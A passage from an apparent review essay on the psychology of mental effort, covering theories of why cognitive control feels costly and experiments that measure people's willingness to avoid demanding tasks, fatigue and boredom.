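In the equations of Shenhav and colleagues, a goal can determine the identity of the control signal, such as colour naming, and affect how much each outcome is worth. A programmer could replace both and keep the rest of the system, including its skills, its costs and its rule for choosing. The theory is therefore compatible with a goal slot, as long as the mind also has something like a budget for effort and puts more effort into goals it values more.

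In people, the two places can hold different goals. An employer can tell a clerk to check invoices, and she will direct her attention to them, but the instruction does not make her care whether they are right. She may care about her wages or her manager's opinion, and her effort will depend on how much the checking seems to affect these. Someone who says that humans can adopt any goal may mean only that humans can direct control at any task.

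The theory supports value-scaled deployment over equal deployment, because effort should rise with reward until the added benefit no longer justifies more effort. It helps much less in deciding whether a goal's content matters in its own right. The equations convert every outcome into a single measure of value before comparing them, so by assumption it makes no further difference whether the outcome is money or an animal's welfare. Knowledge and past experience can still have an effect through the probabilities or the learned weights.

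### The risk of a circular explanation

Inferring a goal's value from performance makes the theory true by definition, and the problem gets worse if the costs are unknown too. In the worked example, if each unit of control costs the volunteer b, her best accuracy becomes

1 − b/(kR)

A score of 90% then fits a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. It fits equally well with a reward of 40 and a cost of 4, or with a reward of 20 and a cost of 1 if control is half as effective. When her score drops, a supporter of the theory can always reply that she must have valued the goal less, found the work more unpleasant or become less confident that effort would help.

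Maramotti and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty. They estimated "motivation" from the speed and accuracy of the volunteers' responses. They did not ask the volunteers how motivated they were or vary the reward. The finding is more than a restatement of the scores, because the model might have explained the change mainly by weaker habits. But it can't show that wanting to do well made people do better.

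One remedy is to estimate the unknown quantities in one condition and use them to predict another. If the volunteer scores 75% when R is 4, then b/k must be 1, and the formula predicts 90% when R is 10. A score of 80% would count against this version of the model but would not refute the general theory, because a researcher could choose another curve for the cost of control, or argue that £10 is not worth two and a half times as much to her as £4. Researchers have less room for such adjustments if they measure the cost of control separately, through choices between easy and hard work.

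Bustamante and colleagues had some of these protections. They set the model's cost parameters in advance and measured control by which task people chose instead of inferring it from speed. They also predicted that participants would make a costly mistake, and participants did choose the harder task, colour naming, more often on the misleading trials than on comparison trials where reading also paid. A general liking for colour naming would not explain that difference.

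## Theories of why mental control is costly

Shenhav and colleagues' equations subtract a cost from the benefit of control without explaining where that cost comes from. Checking invoices takes little muscle and does no obvious harm, yet most people soon want a break. In a later review, *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017), Shenhav and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear what limits people's control and why those limits make it feel costly. One possible answer is that people would mix tasks up if they did many at once. Others are that control uses energy or produces waste, and that attention given to one task is unavailable for a better one. These answers have different implications for whether one goal can be costlier to pursue than another the person values equally.

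### Interference between tasks

Suppose a volunteer doing the Stroop task sees the word GREEN printed in red and has to name the ink colour aloud while pressing a key for the word. The key-press task can interfere with the colour naming, even though one uses the word and her hand and the other uses the colour and her voice. Pressing the key depends on the same internal representation of the word (a pattern of brain activity that stands for it) as ordinary reading does, and years of reading aloud have connected that representation to her voice.

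Suppose the colour gives 1 unit of support to saying "red". If she only has to name the colour, she can turn the word's representation down to 0.2, so "green" gets only 0.2 units of support and she says "red". To press the right key, she needs the word at full strength, which gives 1 unit of support to saying "green". The two responses then have equal support, and she says the wrong one half the time.

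She could avoid this by doing the tasks one after the other. She could also learn a second representation of the word, connected only to her hand, but this takes practice. If learning it takes 300 seconds and saves one second each time she does both tasks, she recovers that time after 300 occasions. If she expects to do them together only fifty times, she is better off keeping the shared representation and doing one task at a time.

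Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated neural networks. Networks that learn tasks with a common structure tend to form shared representations, which help them learn faster and generalise to other tasks but make it harder to do several at once. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, treated the choice between shared and separate representations as an optimisation problem. They wrote simple equations for how quickly a learner improves with each, and used them to define an ideal learner, whose best choice depends on the demands of its environment. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) examines the same trade-off in deep networks, which have many layers.

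Even a small overlap between tasks can cause severe interference in these networks, according to *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, a review of theories of mental effort by Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026). A mind that relies on shared representations therefore has to restrict itself to one demanding task at a time. Otto and colleagues point out that a brain with several independent control systems might not do better, because those systems could issue conflicting commands. People can learn to do two tasks at once, but only with extreme amounts of practice and mostly when the tasks have little in common.

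If this is why control is costly, people should dislike tasks that tie up shared representations for a long time or involve a lot of overlap. Otto and colleagues cite some evidence for both. People would rather update the contents of their memory frequently than hold the same contents for longer. They also avoid switching between rules that apply to the same stimuli and responses. In an experiment that measured how much pay people demanded for slightly different versions of a memory task, resisting distractors was one of the components for which they demanded more. These results fit the theory, but people also tend to make more mistakes on tasks with more overlap, and they may simply dislike making mistakes.

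Because of interference, the content of a goal can affect how much effort it takes. Our barrister could read a case file to find weak points to attack or to find terms that both sides might accept. If she has used the same representations for attack for twenty years, she needs extra control to suppress her old responses when she looks for a settlement, even if she values both goals equally. In the anagram test, the task is the same whether she works for money or for the animal shelter, so the overlap in representations should be nearly the same. The effort could still differ if one reward caused distracting thoughts, for example if working for the shelter made her see animal names in the letters.

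### Energy and waste products

An older theory is that self-control uses up glucose, the brain's main fuel. Holton and Holton (2026) note in *When do we experience effort?* that other researchers have since challenged both the evidence for this and the wider theory that self-control draws on a limited store. The glucose theory also has trouble explaining why control is tiring when seeing usually isn't, since a fuel shortage across the whole brain should impair vision too.

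Mental effort also uses little extra energy. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, but Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, estimate that a demanding task raises the brain's consumption by only about 5%. The brain runs on roughly 17 watts, so the increase is less than one watt, or about six kilocalories over eight hours, the energy in a gram and a half of sugar. In one study they describe, brain networks changed most when people began an easy task, and a harder version added little further change. A shortage of energy across the whole brain therefore poorly explains why people prefer easy tasks to hard ones.

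Fuel shortages in particular brain regions are harder to rule out. Halperin and Vigotsky (2024), in *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort*, cite animal experiments in which mental tasks reduced glucose in parts of the brain without changing the level in the blood. They define effort as the energy a person uses to perform an action, but they also recognise other limits. Someone who can't count backwards quickly in sevens may lack the computational ability rather than the fuel. There is also evidence that brains save energy in ways that reduce performance. Researchers improved long-term memory in flies and mice by lifting a restriction on energy production in the animals' memory circuits.

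A more recent version of the energy theory concerns waste as well as fuel. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, studied glutamate, a chemical that neurons release to excite one another. Glutamate is useful inside cells but can be toxic if too much builds up outside them. For six and a quarter hours, 24 people did hard letter tasks while 16 others did easy versions. In one task, participants compared each letter with the previous one (easy) or with the one three places back (hard). In another, they classified letters by one of two rules. In every 24 letters, the rule changed once in the easy version and 12 times in the hard version.

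After each block, participants chose between €50 and a smaller sum. Depending on the choice, the €50 came with a long delay, a demanding session of mental work, a demanding session on an exercise bike or a high risk of getting nothing. The smaller sum came with little or none of the same drawback. The researchers had adjusted the smaller sums beforehand so that each person initially chose them about half the time. During the day, the group with hard tasks shifted towards the smaller sums, while the other group showed no significant change. The shift appeared in choices involving delay or effort, but not risk. Both groups still got more than 80% of the letter tasks right, and their ratings of their own tiredness rose by similar amounts.

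The researchers also used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a scan that estimates chemical concentrations in living tissue. By the end of the day, the group with hard tasks had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex than the other group. The difference was significant on two of three measures (p = 0.03) but not on the third (p = 0.10), and the groups did not differ in the visual cortex. Wiehler and colleagues concluded that the brain keeps glutamate within safe limits by making control more costly.

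However, Wiehler and colleagues had expected glutamate to rise in the group with hard tasks, and the difference arose mainly because it fell in the other group. They suggest that the unfamiliar scanner had raised everyone's level in the morning. Glutamate and the related chemical glutamine did diffuse more freely after hard work, perhaps because more of these chemicals were outside the cells. People whose diffusion rose more also shifted more towards low-cost options (r = 0.43), but this shift did not correlate significantly with glutamate concentration. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations and that showing that glutamate limits control would require altering it directly.

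Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, argues that the difference in glutamate was too large to come from a toxic build-up outside the cells. He puts the difference at 10–11%, or about 1 millimole per litre averaged over the tissue. The space outside the cells is a fifth of the volume, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be 5 millimoles per litre. That is more than a thousand times the normal level and roughly a hundred times a level that kills neurons within minutes. Möller thinks the result may instead reflect changes in how cells produce energy, or that the easy tasks became routine and needed less activity. He still finds it plausible that hard work exhausts some resource.

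Later work has not settled the matter. Lee, Lin and colleagues, in *Task‐Related Neurotransmitter Dynamics in the Visual Cortex*, report preliminary evidence that changes in glutamate and glutamine in the visual cortex are related to performance on tasks that require people to stay alert. If so, such changes also occur outside the regions that exert control. The review *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* considers another possible cause of mental fatigue, the regulation of charged particles in the fluid between cells.

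On any of these theories, the cost of control should depend on how much control a person exerts and how much she has already exerted, whatever her goal. An hour of work for money should use as much energy and leave as much waste as an equally intense hour of work for the animal shelter. If she always worked for the shelter in the evening, she might seem to find that goal more tiring, which is one reason the anagram test randomizes the order of its rounds.

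### The value of doing something else

The *opportunity cost* of a task is the value of the best alternative that a person gives up by doing it. In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that felt effort is the mind's measure of the costs of continuing a task, especially its opportunity cost. Some mental processes can serve only one task at a time, so it makes sense to compare the value of the current task with that of the alternatives. The unpleasant feeling encourages people to switch when something better is available.

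Suppose a clerk values an hour of checking invoices at 6 and an hour of planning her holiday at 4, and both need her full attention. A friend then sends her pictures of a cheap villa, and the value of planning rises to 8. Checking the invoices is no harder than before, but it should now feel more effortful. Wanting coffee would not add to the effort in the same way, because she can drink it while she works.

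Opportunity cost less obviously explains why a harder task feels more effortful when the alternatives stay the same. The usual test case is the N-back task, which Wiehler and colleagues used, in which people compare each letter with the one N places back. People report more effort as N increases. But if the best alternative is daydreaming, its value doesn't depend on N, so the opportunity cost should not rise with N. A supporter of the theory can answer that easier versions leave more room for daydreaming. If daydreaming is worth 4, the cost is 1.6 for an easy version that takes up 40% of the capacity daydreaming needs, and 3.6 for a hard version that takes up 90%. Otto and colleagues accept that this would work but think the theory may be too flexible, because its predictions depend so much on how one defines the cost.

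Wiehler and colleagues also object that if a person has a good reason to change activities, the brain could make the change without producing fatigue. Depression and burnout are also hard to explain this way, because the fatigue in these conditions prevents people from enjoying the alternatives. But higher pay can improve performance even when people are exhausted, which suggests that they still have the ability and that their fatigue depends partly on what they stand to gain.

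Under this theory, the effort of pursuing a goal depends on the person's other goals. The clerk's invoices could become more effortful because of an unrelated villa, and the effort could change over minutes or hours as her alternatives do. If she has the same alternatives while working towards two goals she values equally, the theory gives no reason for one to feel more effortful than the other. A goal's content matters only indirectly, when it makes an alternative more or less attractive.

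### Does effort feel like a cost?

Holton and Holton, a neuroscientist and a philosopher, argue that cost is the wrong way to explain the feeling of effort. They imagine someone reading a difficult book that is worth 10 to her when she could be watching television, which is worth 5. Reading feels effortful at first, but the book turns out to be good and its value rises to 15. The effort disappears, although television is still worth 5. A cost-based theory can explain this only by comparing the value of television with the value of the book.

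The same person then cycles up a steep hill to a party. She hears that good friends will be there, then that Beyoncé has arrived, so the party becomes worth far more than anything else she could do. Cycling up the hill still feels effortful. Here the cost seems to be absolute, since a better party doesn't make it go away. Holton and Holton conclude that cost-based theories switch between two meanings of "cost".

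One reply is that effort has two sources. Cycling uphill has a physical cost that does not depend on the alternatives, while reading has an opportunity cost that does. This reply loses the appeal of a single explanation, but a theory of mental effort does not have to explain physical effort. A harder case for it is a contestant who divides large numbers in her head to win a million pounds. She presumably still finds the division effortful, although nothing else she could be doing is nearly as valuable. A theory of mental effort therefore also seems to need a cost that does not depend on the alternatives.

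In the book example, the reader may also need less control to follow the plot once she knows the characters, so the book's value is not all that changes. Otto and colleagues also discuss the possibility that people feel effort when they put in a lot and detect little progress. This would explain why an absorbing book feels easy and why dividing large numbers feels hard however high the prize.

Another objection is that many costs don't feel like effort. A child who does her homework gives up a television programme, and a child who watches television risks a rebuke from her teacher. Both are costs, but only the homework feels effortful. One could answer that the feeling reflects only present costs, whereas the rebuke comes tomorrow. Holton and Holton respond with the example of a couple in a furious argument. Each partner may know that the argument is hurting them both now and that they could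 spend the time better, but they can keep arguing without effort and need effort to stop.

The philosopher Juan Pablo Bermúdez offers a compromise: effort is the feeling of resisting an impulse to stop, and the strength of the impulse reflects the estimated cost. This explains why a person who only imagines a steep climb feels no effort. Holton and Holton think the impulse explains effort without any reference to cost. On their view, people feel effort when they resist signals such as pain, hunger, boredom or temptation, whether the signal is to stop or to continue. For example, a girl absorbed in a video game needs more effort to come down to supper than to keep playing.

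Holton and Holton also distinguish such signals from habit. Someone who has agreed to go to a bar after work may turn towards home out of habit. When a colleague points out the mistake, she turns round without any sense of effort. This is hard to reconcile with Maramotti and colleagues' definition of effort as a departure from habit, at least as an account of the feeling of effort. But Holton and Holton must be able to identify the signals without asking which ones are effortful to resist, or their theory is circular too. They acknowledge this and leave the full list to future research.

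The cost of control could affect people's choices without changing how much effort they feel. In Wiehler and colleagues' experiment, hard work changed people's choices, but the group that did it did not report more tiredness than the group that did easy work. The two groups may have used the rating scale differently, but the result is a reason to distinguish felt effort from the cost that affects choices.

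### Tests that could separate the theories

Researchers cannot tell from a fall in performance alone which kind of cost has risen. The volunteer who judges sums might become less accurate because a distracting conversation uses the same number words, because she has worked all day or because she would rather be outside. To separate the theories, researchers have to change one of these things and keep the others constant.

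| Change | Interference | Energy or waste | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better use of the same attention becomes available | No change, unless thoughts about it intrude | No change | The cost rises |
| A second task starts to use the same representations, but is no more valuable | The cost rises | It rises only if the person exerts more control | It rises only if she has to give up more |
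| The person has done hours of hard work, but has the same alternatives | No change | The cost rises | No change, unless she now values rest more |

The day-long experiment comes closest to the last of these tests. Both groups spent the same time in the laboratory, so boredom and the passing of time can't easily explain why only the group with hard tasks shifted towards low-cost options. This favours the theory that the cost builds up with use. But a supporter of the opportunity cost theory could reply that the hard tasks left less room for daydreaming, which made people keener to rest by the evening. Measuring how much each group would pay for a break could help test that reply.

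The N-back task is less useful for separating the theories. Otto and colleagues trained artificial networks on easy and harder versions of the task and estimated the cost under three accounts, including the interference account. The second account, a variant of the energy theory, ties the cost to the energy needed to push the brain into states it doesn't easily reach, and the third measures the cost by how much information the person has to process. The estimated cost was higher for the harder version under all three. Otto and colleagues suggest calculating each measure from a person's brain activity and comparing it with that person's ratings of effort.

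The amount of information may be another source of cost. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that people's behaviour best fitted a mental cost that rises faster than the complexity of the rule they use to choose actions. But if updating information is the main cost, people should prefer to keep the contents of memory unchanged, and in the memory experiments they showed the opposite preference.

The theories can also be true together. If the clerk could check invoices and plan her holiday at the same time, neither would have an opportunity cost, so Kurzban's proposal needs some limit on what people can do at once, which interference could provide. Changes in metabolism could then explain why an hour of checking is more costly at the end of a hard day than in the morning, even if the alternatives are no better. But combining the theories increases the risk of circular explanation, because a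 supporter could adjust more costs to fit a result.

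## Choice experiments on the price of mental effort

If theorists can adjust the cost of control to fit a result, researchers need to measure that cost without inferring it from performance. One way is to let people choose between easy and hard mental work. If both options pay the same and people still prefer the easy one, they presumably want to avoid the extra effort. The smallest amount of extra pay that persuades a person to choose the hard option is that person's price for the effort.

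### Two decks of cards

In 1954, the psychologist Gordon Allport wrote that "effort, except in the area of our most intense interests, is disagreeable". Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) quote this line in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* as one of many statements of an idea that nobody seemed to have tested directly. Nearly all existing experiments were about physical effort, so Kool and colleagues devised the *demand selection task* to test mental effort.

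On each turn, a participant takes a card from one of two decks on a screen. The card shows a number. If the number is blue, she says whether it is less than five, and if it is purple, she says whether it is even. She isn't told that the colour changes from one card to the next 10% of the time in one deck and 90% of the time in the other. The questions are the same in both decks, but the second deck requires her to switch rules much more often, which takes more mental control. The researchers measure how often she chooses the easier deck. Someone who didn't mind switching would choose it about half the time.

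In the first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between an easier and a harder deck. On average they took the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of them took it more than half the time. Kool and colleagues found similar preferences with other kinds of work.

| What made one option harder | Participants | Average choice of the easier option |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between two questions about numbers | 43 | 68% |
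| Frequent changes in how to respond to letters | 24 | 64% |
| Switching, with eight different pairs of options | 12 and 25 (two groups) | 67% and 61% |
| Subtractions in which one has to carry a digit | 16 | 73% |
| Switching, after a separate test of switching ability | 19 | 67% |

In the experiment with letters, people had no preference at first but developed one by the third five-minute run, as one would expect if they had to learn which option was easier.

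People might choose the easier deck for reasons other than effort. Participants had no reason to think it would get them home sooner, because Kool and colleagues had told them that the session would last an hour however fast they worked. They might have wanted to avoid mistakes, which were slightly more common with the harder deck (2.6% against 1.7%), but the 14 participants who made mistakes at a higher rate with the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. People also were not simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Twelve said that they had never noticed a difference in how often the colour changed, even after hearing about it, and they took the easier deck 71% of the time.

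The harder items also took longer, so people may have wanted to finish each item quickly. Kool and colleagues tested this with a game in which players won by either filling a grid with pieces or emptying it, four pieces at a time. The right key depended on the colour of the pieces, and changing from filling to emptying reversed the rule. In many games, the number of pieces suddenly jumped, so that a player who had been filling the grid could now win sooner by emptying it, or vice versa. After such a jump, players kept to the slower strategy 43% of the time, whereas they chose it only 34% of the time at the start of a game, when they had no rule to give up. They were apparently willing to take longer to win to avoid switching.

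When another group earned one or ten cents for every game they finished, the difference nearly disappeared (32% against 30%). Money should not have had this effect if the earlier result came only from habit, with players continuing to press left for blue because they had just learned to do so.

The strength of the preference varied between people, and some of the variation was related to ability. Before one experiment, Kool and colleagues measured how much each participant slowed down when the rule changed. People who slowed down more later avoided switching more (r = 0.54). With only 19 participants, the size of this correlation is uncertain, but it suggests that capacity and deployment are not independent. A student who knows little about theatre may find theatre problems more effortful and therefore put less effort into them. Her lack of knowledge would then lower her score both directly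 and by reducing her effort, even if she valued success in theatre as much as in other subjects.

### Adjusting the offer

The demand selection task shows which option people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. On 87% of trials in *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, participants chose a simple task with a colour cue over one that required judging numbers of items. That is more than Kool and colleagues' 68%, but neither percentage measures how much participants would have given up to avoid the harder work.

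Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the cost of mental effort in money. Their procedure, *effort discounting*, measures how much effort reduces the value of a reward. Participants first practised several levels of the N-back, a letter-comparison task that gets harder as N increases. The researchers named the levels by colour so that the numbers would not influence how participants valued them. Each participant then chose between repeating a harder level for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for $1.00. The offer for the 1-back rose each time she chose the harder level and fell each time she chose the 1-back, and each change was half as big as the previous one.

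Suppose a participant would be equally happy with $2.00 for the 3-back and $1.40 for the 1-back. She turns down $1.00 for the 1-back, so the offer rises to $1.50, which she accepts. It then falls to $1.25, which she turns down. The next offers are about $1.38, $1.44 and $1.41, and after six choices the procedure has settled within a cent or so of her true point of indifference. The value of the harder offer to her, as a share of its face value, is

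1.40 / 2.00 = 0.70

She would therefore give up $0.60, or 30% of the larger reward, to avoid the extra effort. She has a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers pick one of her choices at random and have her repeat that level for the stated pay. They told participants that the pay depended on keeping up their effort, not on their scores.

The first experiment had 25 participants aged 18 to 30 and 25 aged 63 to 88. They valued offers less as the level got harder. On average, $2.00 for the 4-back was worth the same to the younger group as $0.98 for the 1-back, so they needed an extra $1.02 to do the harder task. The older group needed an extra $1.60. Within both groups, some people always took the easiest level and others always took the harder one.

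People also did worse at the harder levels, so they might have been avoiding failure. When Westbrook and colleagues statistically controlled for accuracy and speed, difficulty still predicted how much people valued the offers. A comparison between age groups supports this. The older group was about as accurate on the 3-back as the younger group was on the 4-back, but still valued the 3-back offer less than the younger group valued the 4-back offer.

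The age difference has other possible explanations. Older people might care less about a dollar, although income did not explain the difference in a second experiment with 33 new participants. In that experiment, the older group tended to say that getting a high score had mattered more to their choices. Once the researchers allowed for these answers, the effect of age narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Some of the older participants may therefore have been paying to avoid doing badly.

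The second experiment also varied the sum at stake. An offer of $1 for the 3-back was worth $0.60 on average, and an offer of $5 was worth $3.07, so the same level of difficulty cost people $0.40 in one case and $1.93 in the other. If effort had a fixed price, as in the earlier example where the cost is subtracted from the reward, the difference would have been $0.40 both times. People may instead think of effort as taking away a share of the reward. Researchers who measure the price of effort with small rewards can't assume it will be the same for large ones.

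Westbrook and colleagues also compared people's choices with their scores on the Need for Cognition Scale, which measures how much people seek out and enjoy demanding thought. People with higher scores required less extra pay, but the relationship was weak, accounting for about 10% of the variation. In a later review, Zerna and colleagues reported that one study found the relationship disappeared after controlling for performance, and another found no relationship.

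### People who choose the harder level

Westbrook and colleagues' procedure never lets anyone take a harder level for less money, so a participant who finds the 1-back so dull that she would pay to avoid it looks the same as one who doesn't mind either way. Westbrook and colleagues recognised this problem, and *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* (Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues, 2023) presents a version designed to avoid it.

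The researchers first asked people which of two levels they would rather do if both paid €1. They asked this three times for every pair of levels from the 1-back to the 4-back. The level a person chose at least twice counted as her preferred one. She then chose between that level, for an adjustable amount starting at €1, and the other level for a fixed €2. If she prefers the 2-back to the 1-back and is indifferent between €1.60 for the 2-back and €2 for the 1-back, she is giving up 40 cents to avoid the easier task. For each level, the researchers then averaged the values from all the pairs that included it.

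Of the 116 young adults who took part, most of them women, 71 consistently preferred the 1-back, 18 the 2-back, 9 the 3-back and 13 the 4-back. The remaining five had no consistent favourite. Although about a third of the participants liked one of the harder levels best, the average value fell as the levels became harder, most steeply between the 2-back and the 3-back, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

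Zerna and colleagues asked people what mainly guided their choices. About 34% said they wanted to avoid effort, 22% wanted a challenge and 11% wanted to avoid boredom. Others gave their own reasons, such as wanting a fair balance between effort and pay, or not wanting to perform badly when being paid.

The payments in this experiment were imaginary, which makes the exact prices less trustworthy. But the work was real, and participants expected to repeat a level they had chosen, so imaginary pay does not easily explain why people picked a harder level when an easier one offered the same pay. If they had wanted to seem keen, more than 13 of them would probably have chosen the 4-back.

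The questionnaire was less informative than the study's title suggests. People who scored above the median on Need for Cognition found the 3-back and 4-back less demanding than the others did, but the planned test found no significant relationship between questionnaire scores and the value people placed on the lower n-back levels. A difference in value appeared only in exploratory analyses, mainly for the 4-back.

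Kool and colleagues had found almost no one who preferred the harder option. In their three experiments that used several pairs of options, no participant strongly preferred the harder one. They suspected that the few who had seemed to do so in their earlier experiments had just liked a certain deck or position on the screen. The contrast may be due to the tasks, since constantly switching between two trivial questions is a nuisance, while a longer memory test with feedback on one's score can feel like a game. It may also matter how much the options differ in difficulty. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, researchers took each person's skill into account and offered two levels that were fairly close together. On average, participants were nearly indifferent, though some preferred the harder level and some the easier.

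### Disliking effort and learning to like it

Ratings during these tasks are mostly consistent with Allport's view. Westbrook and colleagues' younger participants rated their frustration at 5.9 on a scale from 0 to 21 after the 1-back and 11.7 after the 4-back. In Zerna and colleagues' experiment, people found the tasks more aversive as they became harder. But in Westbrook and colleagues' study, the sense of failure also rose, from 6.3 to 13.0, so the ratings don't show how unpleasant effort would be if it always succeeded.

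People also do crosswords and sudoku for fun. Kool and colleagues compare them to weightlifters, who find the weight a burden but lift it for another reward, such as a sense of achievement. On this account, effort always counts against a task, but other rewards can outweigh it. Kool and colleagues argue that the theory can be tested, even though one could invent a hidden reward for every puzzle, because it clearly predicts that people will avoid effort when the other rewards are small or equal. Their own experiments confirm this prediction. The preferences in Zerna and colleagues' experiment are harder to interpret, because a person might choose the 3-back over the 1-back either because she enjoys the effort itself or because she dislikes boredom more than effort.

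Experience could also change how much people dislike effort. In 1992, the psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that rewarding people for hard work makes effort itself less unpleasant, an effect he called *learned industriousness*. A child whose parents praise her for persisting with difficult sums might later persist with difficult music, even when nobody praises her.

To show that people can learn to like effort, an experiment has to distinguish liking it from expecting it to pay. Bustamante and colleagues' participants chose colour naming too often after it had been rewarded, but they could still earn money, so they may have wrongly expected it to pay rather than enjoyed the work. Learned liking would be a better explanation if people still preferred the task once they knew the payments had stopped, and better still if the preference extended to a different kind of task.

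Learned industriousness would matter for minds whose goals can be replaced. If rewards for effort made effort in general less unpleasant, a person with the right upbringing would use more of her capacity for any goal she adopted, which is compatible with value-scaled deployment. If they made only the rewarded kind of work less unpleasant, the result would be content-dependent competence.

### Choosing a task and doing it well

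One experiment illustrates how much a refusal can leave unexplained. In *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition*, Yoshida, Saito and colleagues (2026) offered 33 people 5, 10 or 20 points for correctly saying whether a number of dots was odd or even. The easy version had up to 4 dots, the medium one 7 to 10 and the hard one 13 to 16, and people had four seconds to answer. They could accept or refuse each offer. They accepted 96% of the easy offers, 91% of the medium ones and only 50% of the hard ones, even though they had been told to score as many points as possible.

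They may have found counting 15 dots too much trouble, or they may have expected to get it wrong. Suppose two people would each give up 10 points to avoid the hard task. One expects to be right 90% of the time, so an offer of 20 points for a correct answer is worth 18 to her, and she accepts. The other expects to be right 45% of the time, so the same offer is worth 9 to him, and he refuses. They dislike effort equally, and if he has underestimated himself, they may also be equally able. Westbrook and colleagues' method reduces this problem by paying people whatever their score, but does not eliminate it, because people can dislike failing even when it doesn't lower their pay.

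Yoshida and colleagues also measured *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and judge one's own thinking. In a separate task, participants judged which of two squares contained more dots and said how sure they were. The researchers calculated how well each person's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, adjusting for their skill at the task. People whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy accepted more offers in the counting task (r = 0.43) and scored more points (r = 0.35). Average confidence made no detectable difference.

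The results give only limited support to the idea that people with poor self-knowledge turn down work they could do. People with better metacognition were less sensitive to the size of the reward, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest that they were less swayed by the points on each offer and more concerned with their total. The correlations are also moderate and come from a small group, and the researchers tested several, so chance could have produced some of them.

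Boredom is harder to rule out than error, because it can lead people to choose either the easier or the harder task. Someone who has done forty rounds of the 1-back may pick the 3-back for a change. Kool and colleagues suggest that a wish for variety is one reason people didn't always choose the easier deck. Researchers can fix the length of a session, but they can't easily make an easy task and a hard one equally interesting.

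These experiments also vary the work and the pay while leaving the purpose much the same. They show that people weigh effort against reward, which fits value-scaled deployment, but they don't test Allport's exception for our most intense interests, because few people are intensely interested in tasks like judging whether a number is even. Effort discounting could test the exception by comparing two purposes. In the anagram test, the volunteer was indifferent between £20 for herself and £35 for the animal shelter. Suppose that for her own money she is also indifferent between £20 for hard anagrams and £14 for easy ones, so the extra effort lowers the value of the reward by 30%. If the purpose doesn't affect this discount, £35 for the shelter from hard anagrams should be worth the same to her as £24.50 from easy ones, as long as she weighs the shelter's money against her own at the same rate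 for smaller sums. If it takes £30 from easy anagrams to match the £35, the discount is only about 14% when she works for the animals.

Even then, the researcher would have learned which tasks she is willing to take on, not how well she does them. Kool and colleagues' participants avoided the deck where the rule kept changing, but when they did draw from it, they answered more than 97% of the cards correctly. A clerk might give up part of her wages to avoid checking invoices and still check them carefully when she has to, while her colleague might volunteer for the job because it pays well and then daydream through it.

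## Experiments on fatigue and boredom

The colleague who volunteers to check invoices and then daydreams may have concentrated hard at first. The invoices and the pay are the same at eleven o'clock as at nine, so something else must have changed. Her ability to concentrate may have declined, or thinking about other things may have become more attractive.

### Rest and exploration as alternatives

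Kurzban's proposal that effort reflects opportunity cost doesn't specify which alternatives matter or why their value should grow over a morning. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, built a model in which the alternatives are stopping to think over what one has already learned and finding out something new. Either way, a person gives up some reward now to make better decisions later. In the model, people experience the value of thinking things over as fatigue and the value of exploring as boredom.

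The account of fatigue draws on research with rodents. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, fire when the animal is in a particular place. When it rests, these cells often fire in sequence, as if it were running a route again. This replay is about 25 times faster than running, but it rarely happens while the animal is moving, so replay and action compete for time. Agrawal and colleagues calculate whether a pause for replay is worth it:

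net value of replay = γ^τ × B − (1 − γ^τ) × V

Here B is how much the replay would improve future rewards, V is the reward expected from acting straight away, and γ^τ is the discount for the time the replay takes. Suppose V is 100 and γ^τ is 0.99, so the delay reduces rewards by 1%. Pausing then loses 1 from the reward for acting. If replay would add 3 to future rewards, its net value is 0.99 × 3 − 1 = 1.97, so resting is better. Once the task is so familiar that replay would add only 0.5, the net value is about −0.5, so it is better to keep working.

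Agrawal and colleagues simulated a learner finding its way through a grid. The learner did no replay on its first attempt, when it had nothing to go over, then a lot while it was learning, and none once it had learned the way. An easier grid led to less replay, which is the model's explanation for why hard tasks are more tiring. It is less clear why a bookkeeper who mastered her work years ago is still tired at the end of the day. One answer is that her work never becomes fully automatic. In another version of the model, where the rewards keep changing, the replay never stops.

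For boredom, they use a choice between two options. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 each round with equal probability, but the person sees its value only when she chooses it. On average it stays at 0, so someone who cared only about the next payment would never choose it. But the longer she ignores it, the further it may have moved. If she looks and it has risen above 1, she can stay with it. Otherwise she can go back to the first option.

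She loses 1 on average by looking, because she gives up a certain 1 for an expected 0. Suppose she has three rounds left afterwards and uses them all on whichever option looks better.

| Rounds since she last knew its value | Average gain in each later round | Gain over three rounds | Worth the cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | No |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.31 | Yes |

After two rounds, for example, there is a one in four chance that the other option has reached 2, which is 1 more than her usual payment. By the fourth round she should switch, even though her present task pays the same as before. If she had six rounds left instead of three, she should check the other option after only two rounds. People do explore more when a game has more rounds left.

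### Willpower as a limited supply

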